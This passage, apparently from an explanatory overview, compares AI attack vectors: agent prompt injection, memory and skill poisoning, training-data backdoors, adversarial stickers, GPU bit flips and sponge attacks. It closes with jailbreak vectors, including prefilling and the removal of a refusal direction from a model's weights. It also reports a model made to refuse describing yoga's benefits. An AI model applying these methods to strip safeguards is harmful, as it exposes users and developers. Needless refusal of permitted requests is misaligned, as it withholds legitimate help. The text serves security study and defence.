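# How different attack vectors produce the same failure in an AI system

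## What are failure modes, attack vectors and triggers?

An AI system fails when it behaves in a way that its developer, operator or user had reason to rule out, such as misreading a road sign, answering a request it should have refused, or sending a private file to a stranger. A failure mode is a kind of wrong behaviour, whatever its cause. The same wrong behaviour can come about in several ways, and each of these is called a route. An attack vector is a route that an attacker uses, and it is named after the place where the attacker's influence enters the system. The trigger is the content or event that sets off the failure on a given occasion.

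These terms come mostly from computer security and adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on systems that learn from data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) dates the first attacks through training data to 2006, against software that learned to recognise computer worms, and to 2008, against spam filters. Much of the recent work concerns agents, which are language models connected to tools, and often to a memory, that carry out tasks in several steps.

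Suppose an AI agent handles a company's mail. It reads incoming messages, searches stored files, and writes and sends replies. One day it sends a confidential salary file to an address outside the company.

An email that arrived that morning may have carried a hidden instruction to forward the file. This would be prompt injection, in which instructions make a model act against its operator's or user's wishes. It is direct if the user types the instructions and indirect if they are in content that the model reads, as in this case. Another possibility is memory poisoning, the planting of false facts or instructions in what an agent stores and later retrieves. Three weeks earlier, someone could have put a false entry into the assistant's memory that gave the outside address as the payroll office's. When a colleague made an ordinary request to send the salaries to payroll, the assistant would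 have sent them to that address. A third possibility is that a developer wrote a mail plugin to copy attachments to himself. This is skill poisoning, the hiding of malicious instructions or code in a tool, plugin or skill that an agent uses. There may also have been no attack, and the assistant may have confused two people called Martin in the address book.

The failure mode is the same in every case, the leak of a private file. The trigger varies independently of the vector. With the hidden instruction, Tuesday's email both carries the attack and triggers it, which makes the vector and the trigger easy to confuse. With the poisoned memory, the trigger is an innocent message from a colleague. An investigator who read only Tuesday's mail would find the hidden instruction but miss the false memory entry and the plugin.

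Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, sorts attacks by the delay between planting and effect. The delay can be zero, when both happen within a single call to the model, or last up to one session. It can also stretch across sessions. In that case the planting looks like a normal write to memory, the effect looks like a normal read, and no single session holds evidence of both. Finally, the delay can have no session limit, as with a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Chu also allows for slow drift, where behaviour goes wrong without any trigger, through accumulated exposure to a biased environment.

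Backdoors show the separation of vector and trigger most plainly. In the literature on models that classify or predict, as Vassilev and colleagues describe it, they are the only attacks that need control of both the training data and the input at the time of use: the attacker plants the behaviour through the data and calls it up through the input. (They add that an attacker can also plant one by altering the training code.)

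A technique is the particular method an attacker uses within a vector. Two emails that hide their instructions in differently worded appeals use two techniques in one vector. An attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's aim under a stated test. A low rate for the techniques a tester tried does not mean that other techniques in the same vector will fail.

### Where influence can enter

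The attack surface of a system is all the places where an attacker can influence it. The mail assistant has five: training data, weights, current input, stored state and tools. They are open to attack at different times, and each requires different things of an attacker.

Attackers can tamper with training data while developers collect it, both before a model's release and before any fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples). Data poisoning means planting examples in this data so that the trained model misbehaves. The attacker needs only a way to get text into the data, not access to the developer's computers. Models need so much text that developers scrape many public sources, which helps the attacker. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens (word fragments). Some datasets are lists of web addresses,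 and a new owner of an address can replace its content. Publishers can help downloaders detect such changes by providing cryptographic hashes, digital fingerprints to compare with the files received, but hashes don't reveal whether the text was already poisoned when the publisher computed them.

The weights are the numbers inside a model that training sets and that determine its behaviour. Poisoned data changes them through training, but an attacker can also change them directly, by offering a doctored model for others to build on or by using a fine-tuning service that a provider sells to customers. Attackers can therefore still change the weights after release wherever a provider publishes them or offers fine-tuning. Vassilev and colleagues cite experiments in which backdoors in the weights persisted after downstream users had fine-tuned the model for their own purposes, and others in which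 they persisted after additional safety training.

Attackers can use the current input whenever the system is in use, and they need little access to do so. A user only has to be allowed to type, while an outsider has to put content where the assistant will read it, which for a mail assistant means knowing an email address. According to Vassilev and colleagues, the underlying weakness is that language models receive data and instructions through the same channel, so text meant only as material can work as a command. Image classifiers have a different weakness in how they handle the current input. They can be misled by adversarial inputs, which someone has deliberately altered to make an unaltered model err.

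*Breaking Agent Backbones* (2025) defines indirect attacks broadly, to include those delivered through uploaded documents, files in a search index, memory entries, tool outputs and tool definitions. That is reasonable for classifying attacks by who appears to be speaking to the model. For defence, it helps to separate memory and tools from an email the model is currently reading, because attacks through these channels require different access and persist for different lengths of time.

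Stored state covers the assistant's memory and any document index it searches. Attackers can use it once the deployed assistant starts saving things, and what they add stays until someone removes it. They need a way to get something written there, which may be indirect. Chu describes a crafted document that corrupts an agent's long-term memory after the agent retrieves it in a routine web search. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents, note that poisoning a closed company index may require an insider, while anyone can write to an open wiki.

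An attacker can exploit a tool when it is installed, when it is updated, and each time it returns a result. To do so, the attacker must write or alter the tool, or control something that a legitimate tool fetches. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) examines skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent loads as needed. A skill's main text reaches the model only when the agent activates the skill, but the short description of every installed skill enters the model's standing instructions before the user asks for anything, even if the agent never uses the skill. *Skill-Inject* (2026), a benchmark built on 23 skills, tests attackers with three levels of access. The first can add one line to a skill's text, the second can also supply a script, and the third can change the description as well.

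### One failure with several vectors, one vector with several failures

Dehghantanha and Homayoun matched eight attack vectors against seven attacker goals and found no neat pairing between them. The table lists six of the vectors and four of the goals.

| Where influence enters | Private data leave | System breaks rules in answers or actions | Attacker gains powers he lacks | Attacker keeps a lasting foothold |
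|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and content the agent reads | yes | yes | yes | |
| Writing to a document index | yes | yes | | yes |
| Agent memory | yes | yes | | yes |
| Tool interfaces | | yes | yes | |
| Connected online services | yes | | yes | |
| Supply chain, including plugins | | | | yes |

The first column of answers lists four vectors that can leak a private file, while the row for agent memory lists three different failures from that one vector.

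A blank in the table means only that Dehghantanha and Homayoun do not list that goal for that vector, so the attack may still be possible. For example, the table shows no data leak for a malicious plugin, which belongs to the supply chain, yet Chu lists a real incident in which a malicious mail plugin, Postmark MCP, leaked mail by blind copy. The cell is blank because Dehghantanha and Homayoun treat supply-chain compromise and lasting footholds as enablers, steps that widen an attacker's reach and often come before an outcome such as a leak.

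In *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) separate 19 attack objectives (the "why") from 40 techniques (the "how"). They file each technique under one objective but warn that techniques often serve several. For example, they file prompt injection among cooperating agents under goal hijacking, but say it can also enable data theft, system manipulation and privilege escalation.

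### Goals and methods in the NIST taxonomy

The closest thing to a standard vocabulary is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev et al.), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March 2025. It classifies an attack by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life at which the attack takes place, and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge of the system, so it separates what an attacker wants from what they can access.

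An attacker may aim to disrupt a system's availability, make it perform wrongly (an integrity violation), or extract restricted information (a privacy compromise). For generative models, a fourth goal is misuse, which means getting around the owner's restrictions on outputs. The capabilities used to attack generative models are control of the training data, control of the model, control of resources the model will read, and query access, which is the ability to submit requests. Attack classes are grouped by the goals they serve and the capabilities they need, and some classes serve several goals. Different attacks can also achieve the same goal. For example, an attacker can cause an integrity violation in a predictive model by altering an input after deployment or by poisoning during training.

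Under the scheme of Vassilev and colleagues, the leak from the mail assistant would count as a privacy compromise, and the hidden instruction as an attack through control of resources. But these categories describe an attacker's goals and means rather than how the system fails. The scheme also leaves out failures that arise from design flaws without an adversary, such as the case of the two Martins in the address book. To compare those failures with attacks, we need the broader concept of a route.

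### Three senses of "the same failure"

"The same failure" can mean that two routes end in the same outcome, break the same rule, or work through the same internal mechanism. Two routes can match in one of these senses and differ in another.

The outcome is the easiest to observe. In all four versions of that Tuesday, the salary file ends up in an outsider's mailbox. But the outcome alone does not show whether anything went wrong. If the finance director had told the assistant to send the file to the firm's auditor, who is also an outsider, sending it would have been correct.

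An outcome is a failure when it breaks a rule, such as one against sending a confidential file outside without its owner's approval. Many outcomes can break that same rule, because the files and recipients can differ. *Bridging AI and Software Security*, a 2025 comparison of agent designs, gives a parallel example from banking, in which an agent must respect a limit on transfers. An attacker might get around the limit by changing the agent's standing instructions or by adding a parameter to the call that moves the money. Whether an action breaks a rule can depend on context. *Skill-Inject* accounts for this in its tests, which include 30 injected instructions that no agent should ever carry out and 41 that can be legitimate in one security setting and harmful in another.

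The mechanism is the chain of steps inside the system, and it differs across the four cases. The hidden instruction works because the model treats part of an email as a command. With the poisoned memory, the model follows a genuine request from a colleague but gets a fact wrong. With the plugin, the model may make no error, because the plugin's own code can make the copy. The mix-up of the two Martins is a faulty lookup.

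A shared label is weak evidence of a shared mechanism. Chu compares two real incidents that carry the same label in the security organisation OWASP's list of risks. One is the Postmark leak, and the other is a flaw that let project files make GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, run an attacker's code. Chu concludes that they need different controls, namely verification of installed components for the Postmark plugin and isolation of tool output for Copilot.

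Recent work increasingly records these things separately, but the terms vary between papers. *MemSecBench* (2026), a set of tests for memory poisoning, labels each case by its consequence, the surface where the poison enters, the mechanism by which memory fails, and the type of memory. It calls the mechanism the "primary failure mode". In *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which sorts 13 types of vulnerability by their location in an agent, "mechanism" means the method of attack. *AgentCanary* (2026) reports results separately by vector.

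The sense in use determines what we can expect of a defence. Suppose the firm trains its assistant to ignore commands inside emails. This targets a mechanism, and if it works, it helps against every route that depends on the model obeying such commands. It doesn't help against the false payroll address, which contains no command, or against the plugin. Now suppose a separate program holds every outgoing message with an attachment until a person confirms the recipient. This targets the outcome, and it may catch failures caused by the hidden instruction, the poisoned memory or the mix-up between the Martins, provided the person looks closely enough.

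Chu argues for a stricter limit. He divides an agent into seven layers and offers a proof that a defence at one layer is no better than no defence against an attack at another. The proof requires that the layers' contents do not overlap, that the defence reads only its own layer, and that the attacker introduces harmful content only in the other. It also assumes that this content changes nothing the defence can read, which is plausible when the content is planted but may not stay true. For example, a check on outgoing mail cannot see a false entry in memory, but three weeks later that entry may cause the agent to send a message to a strange address, which the check can read. Chu's result holds for attacks whose effects never reach the defended layer, and it gives good reason not to expect an email filter to find a doctored plugin. It does not rule out a defence placed further along, where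 the effects of different attacks arrive.

Such a place is a shared step, which several routes must pass through before the failure occurs. For the mail assistant, the obvious candidate is sending the message, though a check on outgoing mail would miss the file if the plugin sent it over its own internet connection.

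## Why can a changed input and a changed model cause the same error?

A model computes its output from its input and its weights, so a change to either can produce the same wrong answer. A toy sign reader with two features is enough to show this.

Let *a* stand for how red a sign is and *b* for how closely its outline matches an octagon. The reader computes

score = 2a + b − 2

and reports "stop" if the score is positive. The multipliers 2 and 1 and the constant −2 are its weights. An ordinary stop sign with a = 1 and b = 1 scores 1, so the reader gets it right.

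If a vandal covers some of the red paint and *a* drops to 0.4, the score becomes 0.8 + 1 − 2 = −0.2, and the reader misses the sign. The reader also misses an untouched sign if someone changes the weight on redness from 2 to 0.9, because the score is then 0.9 + 1 − 2 = −0.1. On a graph with *a* and *b* as its axes, the signs that score zero lie on a straight line, called the decision boundary. Covering the paint moves the sign's point across this line to the negative side. Changing the weight moves the line instead, so the same point is now on the negative side.

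The two changes have different effects on other signs. A slightly redder sign, at (1.05, 1), still scores 1.1 with the original weights, because the vandal changed only the first sign. With the altered weight it scores −0.055, so the reader misses it too. Among signs with a perfect outline, the altered reader misses all those with redness between 0.5 and about 1.11, which the original reader would have got right.

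Two smaller changes can also cause the error together. If *a* drops only to 0.8, the original model still scores the sign at 0.6. If the weight drops only to 1.2, the clean sign still scores 0.2. With both changes, the score is 0.96 + 1 − 2 = −0.04, and the model misreads the sign. This is a simple example of a backdoor, in which the altered model misreads only the marked sign and the original model reads both signs correctly.

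The same geometry applies to real image classifiers, though they have millions of weights and a boundary that nobody can draw. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) compares the two routes. The attacker can alter the target until it crosses the boundary, or add training examples that move the boundary past the target. The second route suits an attacker who cannot alter the target, such as a software maker who wants a malware detector to block a competitor's harmless program.

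Moving the decision boundary far enough to misclassify the target usually causes errors on some neighbouring inputs as well. Suciu and colleagues call this collateral damage, and they measure it by dividing the poisoned classifier's performance by that of the clean one. Too much damage reveals the attack, and the more accurate the clean classifier was, the less damage the attacker can do without being noticed. Both kinds of attack are harder when the attacker doesn't know the victim's features, algorithm or training examples, because the attacker then has to work on a substitute model and hope that the result carries over. When Suciu and colleagues imposed such limits on an existing input attack, it did worse than earlier tests had suggested.

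### One formula for both attacks

Two years later, *A Tale of Evil Twins* (Pang, Ji and colleagues, 2019; presented at a security conference in 2020) put the idea in mathematical form, treating adversarial inputs and poisoned models as two parts of a single optimisation problem.

Let x₀ be an original image and θ₀ the original weights, with x and θ as their altered versions. T is the set of images that the attacker wants the model to misread, and t is the wrong class that the attacker wants for each of them. The loss ℓ(x, t; θ) is small when the altered model confidently puts the altered image in class t. The attacker's problem is then:

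minimise, over θ in F_δ(θ₀), the average over all x₀ in T of [ the minimum over x in F_ε(x₀) of ℓ(x, t; θ) ]

The inner part searches for the best altered image, and the outer part for the best altered model. F_ε(x₀) contains only images within a distance ε of the original, which limits the visible change. F_δ(θ₀) contains only models whose predictions on a reference set of other inputs differ from the original model's by at most δ on average, which limits the side effects of changing the model.

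Several familiar attacks are special cases of this formula. When δ = 0, the model cannot change, and for a single image the formula describes an ordinary adversarial input. When ε = 0, the image cannot change, and the formula describes poisoning aimed at chosen inputs. If the attacker adds the same alteration to every image and wants the same wrong class each time, the formula describes a backdoor, and the shared alteration is its trigger.

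It fits some attacks less well. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of poisoning, separates targeted poisoning and backdoors from indiscriminate poisoning, in which the attacker tries to raise the error on all clean inputs. An indiscriminate attacker isn't trying to leave any other inputs unaffected, so the cap δ has little meaning in that case.

Pang and colleagues describe three aims of an attacker: efficacy (the model gives the wrong answer), fidelity (the altered input still looks like the original) and specificity (the model's answers to other inputs stay the same). An attacker can achieve any two of these in full but never all three, because a successful attack must change either the input, which reduces fidelity, or the model, which reduces specificity. In the toy reader, the vandal's change reduced fidelity and the new weight reduced specificity.

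The formula describes what an attacker wants but doesn't account for whether one person would have the access needed to alter both the model and the image.

### What the joint attack gained

Pang and colleagues studied how the two changes interact by comparing three attackers: one who changed only the image, one who changed only the model, and one who changed both. They picked 1,000 test images as targets from each of four image collections and randomly chose a wrong class for each target. They used the remaining test images to measure collateral damage.

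| Images | Accuracy of the clean model | Average accuracy lost when the attacker changed only the model |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, everyday objects in 10 classes | 95.23% | 0.12% |
| ImageNet subset, 20 classes | 94.56% | 3.83% |
| ISIC, skin lesions in 7 classes | 88.18% | 1.62% |
| GTSRB, German traffic signs in 43 classes | 99.12% | 0.27% |

The last column covers attacks that made the model at least 90% confident in the wrong class. These losses are small, and on traffic signs such a loss would hardly show up in an ordinary accuracy test.

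The main results are relative to an attack that used only one route, whose image change or collateral damage is set to 1. On traffic signs, increasing the image change from 0 to 0.05 cut the collateral damage by more than 0.48. The reverse also held on CIFAR10, where accepting collateral damage of 0.1 reduced the necessary image change by 0.37. Pang and colleagues call this the leverage effect. The absolute reduction on traffic signs was tiny, about 0.13% out of 0.27%, but on the ImageNet subset there was far more damage to avoid.

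A second finding, the amplification effect, is that changing the image and the model together makes the model more confident in the wrong answer than either change alone. On skin lesions, an image change at 0.2 of its maximum gave a confidence of about 0.25, and a model change at 0.2 of its maximum gave about 0.4. Together they gave more than 0.8. The comparison favors the joint attack, which makes both changes and, as Pang and colleagues acknowledge, requires more power over the system. But the larger total change doesn't fully explain the result, because even at the maximum, neither change alone reached 0.9 on any of the four collections, while the joint attack could reach 1 on all of them.

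Pang and colleagues also offer a geometric explanation for the leverage effect. Suppose the boundary near the target starts out flat, and poisoning makes it bulge, like a cap cut from a sphere, until it covers the target. Every input inside the cap changes class, so the cap's volume measures the collateral damage. If the attacker also moves the input part of the way towards the boundary, the cap can be lower, and its volume shrinks faster than its height. In three dimensions, halving the height of a shallow cap leaves about a quarter of the volume. In 50 dimensions, the number Pang and colleagues use in their example, reducing the height by a tenth leaves about 7% of the volume. In one dimension, the "volume" is a length, so it shrinks only as fast as the height.

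The proof assumes that inputs are spread evenly throughout the cap, but real photographs may not be. The measured curves are therefore better evidence, though they show the same pattern.

Because of the leverage effect, an attacker can choose whether to leave more signs of the attack in the input or in the model. Pang and colleagues tested two detectors that look for odd inputs and one that looks for odd models. On the ImageNet subset, as the attacker changed the image more and the model less, the input detectors' detection rates rose from 0.17 to 0.53 and from 0.16 to 0.47, while the model detector's rate fell from 0.63 to 0.44. On CIFAR10, they found a balance between the two changes at which the three detectors had rates of only 0.29, 0.43 and 0.29. Combining an input detector with a model detector improved detection only slightly against a backdoor that they had tuned to evade both.

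The same method made backdoors stronger. An earlier technique, TrojanNN, fixed the trigger before retraining the model to respond to it. When Pang and colleagues adjusted the trigger and the model together, the success rate on traffic signs was 0.39 higher than TrojanNN's for a trigger of the same size and transparency. All of this work studied image classifiers and assumed that the attacker knew the model completely. Whether an attacker could change both the input and the model outside a laboratory depended on access.

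### Three ways to misread a stop sign

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign without changing the model. A car sees a sign from changing distances and angles, so a pattern that works in one photograph may fail in the next. They therefore computed a pattern that worked on average over many real and simulated views, and shaped it to look like graffiti.

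The researchers tested two classifiers they had built. The first, which had 91% accuracy on American signs, read the stickered stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit in all the images taken from fixed positions and in 84.8% of the frames filmed from a moving car. The second, trained mostly on German signs, read it as a speed limit of 80 in 80% of the fixed-position images and 87.5% of the frames. An image counted as a successful attack only if the classifier had read the clean sign correctly from the same position, so a poor view alone can't explain the errors.

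The tests were easier than real driving in some respects. The car drove straight at no more than 20 mph, and the researchers cropped each image to the sign by hand. With rougher automatic crops, the rate of the intended misreading fell to 70% for the first classifier and 60% for the second, although the two classifiers still misclassified the stop sign in 90% and 100% of cases, respectively.

A car also needs an object detector to find the sign in the scene. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) challenged the result on this ground, and *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) accepts that the best detectors of the time resisted these stickers. Eykholt and colleagues replied that an improved version of their method did fool detectors.

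*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), which presents the first large-scale test of such attacks on commercial systems, later found that these systems commonly remember a detected sign until the car has passed it. To hide a sign from such a system, an attack must work at every moment when the system could detect the sign. An attack that succeeds in 84.8% of frames might therefore still fail.

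The input vector also includes techniques that don't require touching the sign. *Adversarial camera stickers* describes a dotted sticker that goes on the camera, so the attacker doesn't have to alter each sign separately.

**A planted backdoor.** In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) made stop signs read as speed limits by changing the model. In their scenario, a customer downloads a sign detector or pays someone else to train one. The dishonest trainer copies some training images, adds a small mark to the sign as a trigger, and gives the copies a false label.

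Three backdoored detectors were each trained to respond to a different mark about the size of a Post-it note: a yellow square, a picture of a bomb or a picture of a flower. With the mark in place, they misread 90.3%, 94.2% and 93.7% of stop signs, respectively, as speed-limit signs. On clean signs, their average accuracy was 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a normally trained detector. A customer who checked only average accuracy on clean images would have little reason to reject them. A customer who checked each class separately might have become suspicious of the bomb detector, which recognised only 76.3% of clean speed-limit signs, compared with 88.3% for the normally trained one.

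Gu and colleagues also photographed a real stop sign with a yellow Post-it note on it, and their backdoored detector labeled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. That was only one photograph, and their test of a variant of the attack that aimed for any wrong label is more informative. On signs with a yellow square, the backdoored detector was 1.3% accurate and a clean detector was 82% accurate, so the square did little harm by itself and most of the failure came from the altered weights. The stickers of Eykholt and colleagues, by contrast, misled an unaltered model with a specially computed pattern. A backdoor doesn't need such a pattern, so the attacker can choose an inconspicuous mark.

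The backdoor also partly survived reuse. Gu and colleagues took the American detector whose backdoor was designed to cause any wrong label and retrained its final layers on clean Swedish signs, as a customer might. The resulting detector was 74.9% accurate on clean signs and 61.6% accurate on marked ones. The accuracy of a Swedish detector derived from a model without the backdoor fell only from 72.7% on clean signs to 70.2% on marked ones.

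**A fault in memory.** The third route changes the weights while the model is running, without altering the sign or the training. Memory chips store bits as electric charge in rows of cells. If a program reads one row repeatedly and fast enough, charge can leak from neighbouring rows until a stored 0 becomes a 1 or the reverse. This effect, known as Rowhammer, lets a program change data it has no permission to write.

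Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to do this on a separate graphics card, an NVIDIA A6000. They found eight bits they could flip and used four of them to attack five image classifiers. These were general-purpose models for ImageNet photographs, not models for reading signs. Flipping one bit cut the accuracy of ResNet50, a widely used classifier, from 80.26% to 0.08%.

The damage depended on which bit was flipped. The weights were 16-bit numbers, with some bits for the scale of the number and others for its digits. Two of the flips hit the highest scale bit, and flipping that bit multiplies a typical weight by about 65,000. These flips ruined all five classifiers, while the other two hit digit bits and did almost nothing. The published figures are the worst of 50 attempts on each model, but with one of the harmful flips, eight attempts were enough for an average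 relative loss of over 99%.

This is a much cruder result than making a model classify a stop sign as a speed limit. In Pang and colleagues' terms, the attack has almost no specificity, because the model gets nearly every input wrong. To cause a precise error, the attacker must flip bits that leave other answers intact. *TBT* (2019) proposed planting a backdoor in a model already in use by flipping a few bits, without touching its training data. Tol, Islam and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models*, then reported the first complete backdoor attack of this kind on real hardware. They needed fewer flips because they optimised the weights and the trigger together, which supports the central claim of *A Tale of Evil Twins* in a setting where each change to the model is hard to make.

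Recent work casts more doubt on how well such backdoors transfer between devices. According to *ROBBIN* (2026), earlier methods assume that an attacker can flip any bit they choose, but each chip has its own weak cells, and flipping the intended bits also flips others. Success on one device is therefore weak evidence that the attack will work on another. Lin and colleagues likewise found no flips on two other cards, an A100 and an RTX 3080.

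Their attack also required error correction to be off. Error correction stores check bits beside the data so that the hardware can repair one wrong bit in a small block and detect two. NVIDIA recommended it as the main defence, and it was enough for about a year. Then Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, produced between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four types of card with error correction off, up to 23,500 times as many as *GPUHammer*. The flips in the memory they tested included 387 pairs that error correction would detect but not repair, and two triples that it could miss entirely. With error correction on, they crashed an A6000 about once an hour and also gained administrator powers on the machine.

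### Access and traces

The three routes call for quite different attackers, and they leave evidence in different places.

| | Stickers on the sign | Planted backdoor | Memory fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | The image that reaches the model | The weights, and later a mark on the sign | Bits of the weights in the graphics card's memory |
| Access needed | The sign or the camera, and in the published attack full knowledge of the model | The training process, or a model that others download; later the sign | Permission to run programs on the same card |
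| Effect on other inputs | None | Slight, unless they carry the mark | Severe in the classifiers tested; smaller if the attacker can choose the bits |
| What remains afterwards | Stickers on the sign | Altered weights in every copy of the model | Possibly error counts, crashes or retired memory rows |

Anyone who can reach a sign can carry out the sticker attack, but the pattern has to suit the model. Eykholt and colleagues had the model's architecture and weights, and left open whether their method would work without them. The backdoor requires far more access at the start, but once the detector is in use, any accomplice with a yellow Post-it note can trigger it. The memory fault requires access to neither the sign nor the training process, but the attacker has to share a graphics card with the model. That can happen in a data centre where customers take turns on one card. It seems less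 likely in a computer sealed inside a car, unless the attacker already has a program running there.

A photograph of the sign would show the stickers and probably the Post-it note too. Cleaning off either one would make the error disappear, so an investigator might wrongly conclude that a backdoored model was sound. The experiment by Gu and colleagues suggests a better check: showing the marked sign to a model known to have no backdoor. If that model reads the sign correctly, the first model's weights are suspect. Those weights may also provide direct evidence, since Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in the backdoored sign detector that became active only when the mark was present.

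A memory fault can escape both of these checks because it changes only the working copy of the model in memory, leaving the sign clean and the model file on disk intact. Any evidence is in the hardware. Lin and colleagues explain that the card counts the errors it corrects, and that an uncorrectable error stops all running programs and leads the card to retire the damaged row of memory. The card keeps none of these records when error correction is off, and even when it is on, a triple bit flip can corrupt data without raising an alarm.

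### When the failure is wasted computing

The argument about inputs and weights also applies to failures other than wrong answers. The amount of computation a model does depends on both, so a change to either can make the model too slow or too expensive to use, even if its answers are correct. This is a failure of availability rather than integrity.

The toy reader can show this too. Suppose its score goes to a unit that passes on positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, as in many neural networks, and the hardware saves energy by skipping multiplications by zero. The faded sign at (0.4, 1) scores −0.2, so the unit outputs zero and the hardware skips the next multiplication. Raising *a* to 0.6 makes the score 0.2, so the hardware has to do the multiplication. Changing the constant from −2 to −1.7 has the same effect, because the untouched sign then scores 0.1. The extra energy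 is trivial for one unit but can add up across the millions of units in a large network.

Shumailov and colleagues (2020) used the name "sponge examples" for inputs crafted to increase a model's energy use and delay. They found language models more vulnerable than image classifiers, partly because a language model's work grows with the length of the text it reads and writes. *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (2022) describes an attacker who tampers with training so that the finished model uses more energy even on ordinary inputs, while its accuracy stays close to normal. As before, the two attacks differ in specificity, since a sponge example slows down one request while sponge poisoning slows down all of them.

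Reasoning models give attackers more room to lengthen the output, because they write out long working before they answer, and the length of that working can vary enormously between requests. *OverThink* (2025) describes an input attack that hides decoy problems in public content the model retrieves while answering a question. The model spends many extra tokens on the decoys but still answers the user's question properly. *BadReasoner* (2025) describes a training attack that uses poisoned examples to plant a backdoor in the model. A trigger in the prompt then makes the model reason for much longer without spoiling the final answer.

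A check on the correctness of answers would miss both attacks. Both would show up in the token count, and a cap on reasoning tokens per request would limit the extra computation in either case. But the cap would also cut off some honest users with hard problems, and it wouldn't prevent outages that start in the hardware, such as the GPU crashes in *GPUThor*. A cloud service can take up to 20 minutes to recover from each of those crashes.

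## How can different interventions stop a language model refusing?

Developers train chat models to refuse some requests, such as those for help making malware. This safety training adjusts the weights until a refusal is the likely response to a harmful request. A jailbreak is an attack that gets the trained model to answer anyway. A model computes a refusal from its input and its weights, just as the sign reader computes a label, so an attacker can prevent the refusal by changing either one. Language models also have a weakness that the sign reader lacks, because they write an answer one token at a time and the first words become part of the input for the rest.

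This gives an attacker four vectors. The last one in the table involves activations, the numbers a model computes while processing an input.

| Vector | What the attacker changes | Access needed | What is affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the prompt | The text of the request | Permission to send a request | The answer to that request |
| Start of the answer | The first words, which the attacker supplies and the model continues | Control of the software that runs the model, or a service that accepts such openings | That answer |
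| Fine-tuning | The weights, through further training | A copy of the weights, or a fine-tuning service | Every later answer from that copy |
| Direct editing | The weights or activations, without further training | A copy of the weights | Every answer while the edit is in place |

Techniques for wording a prompt include persuasion, role-play and adversarial suffixes. An adversarial suffix is a string, usually meaningless to a reader, that a program finds by search and adds to the request. Prefilling, which means supplying the start of the model's answer, is simpler. Anyone who runs a downloaded model can do it, but a company that hosts a model can disallow it. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, tested more than 20 prefilling strategies and found that prefilling worked consistently against all the major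 open-weight models of the time. Some large reasoning models resisted generic openings but not openings tailored to them.

Two papers from June 2024 proposed reasons why such different interventions have the same result. One traced refusal to a single direction in the model's activations, and the other to the first few tokens of its answer.

### Refusal as a direction

As a language model processes a prompt, each layer produces a list of numbers, often several thousand long, for every token. Each list is a point in a space with one dimension for each number. If the model processes harmful requests differently from harmless ones, the points for the two kinds of request should on average lie in different places.

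Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, measured this displacement by averaging a model's activations over each kind of request and subtracting:

r = mean activation on harmful requests − mean activation on harmless requests

They did this at many layers and token positions and kept the one difference that controlled refusal best while changing other behaviour least. To remove the direction, they took each activation x and subtracted the part of it that lies along r. If r̂ is r scaled to length 1, the new activation is

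x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

where r̂ · x measures how far x extends along the direction.

Suppose activations had only two numbers, with an average of (4, 5) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones. Then r is (3, 4), its length is 5, and r̂ is (0.6, 0.8). The harmful average extends 6.4 along this direction and the harmless average 1.4. After removal, both averages are at (0.16, −0.12), so later layers can no longer use the difference between them to decide whether to refuse. In principle, a prompt could have much the same effect without access to the model's internals if its wording lowered the 6.4 to about 1.4.

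Arditi and colleagues tested 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Removing the direction made them refuse far fewer and give unsafe answers. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga might be dangerous.

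Editing the weights so that no part of the model writes anything along r̂ makes the same removal permanent. Arditi and colleagues showed that this is mathematically equivalent to removing the direction during use, and estimated that the computing would cost under $5 for a model with 70 billion parameters. The edited models scored about as well as the originals on most tests of knowledge and reasoning. They consistently did worse on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, and the largest model in each family lost between 1.0 and 3.5 points.

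For Llama-2 7B, the edit's success also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. On 159 harmful requests, the edited model had an attack success rate of 22.6% with its default system prompt and 79.9% without it. The system prompt made little difference for Qwen 7B, which had rates of 79.2% with it and 74.8% without it. An attacker who holds the weights can leave the system prompt out, so the higher figure better reflects the risk from a downloaded Llama-2.

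These models are now old, but the technique is still used on newer ones. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) compares recent models such as Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4 with their predecessors and finds that removing refusal has not become uniformly harder. It also warns that counting refusal phrases can give very different results from stronger ways of judging the answers.

### One direction or several

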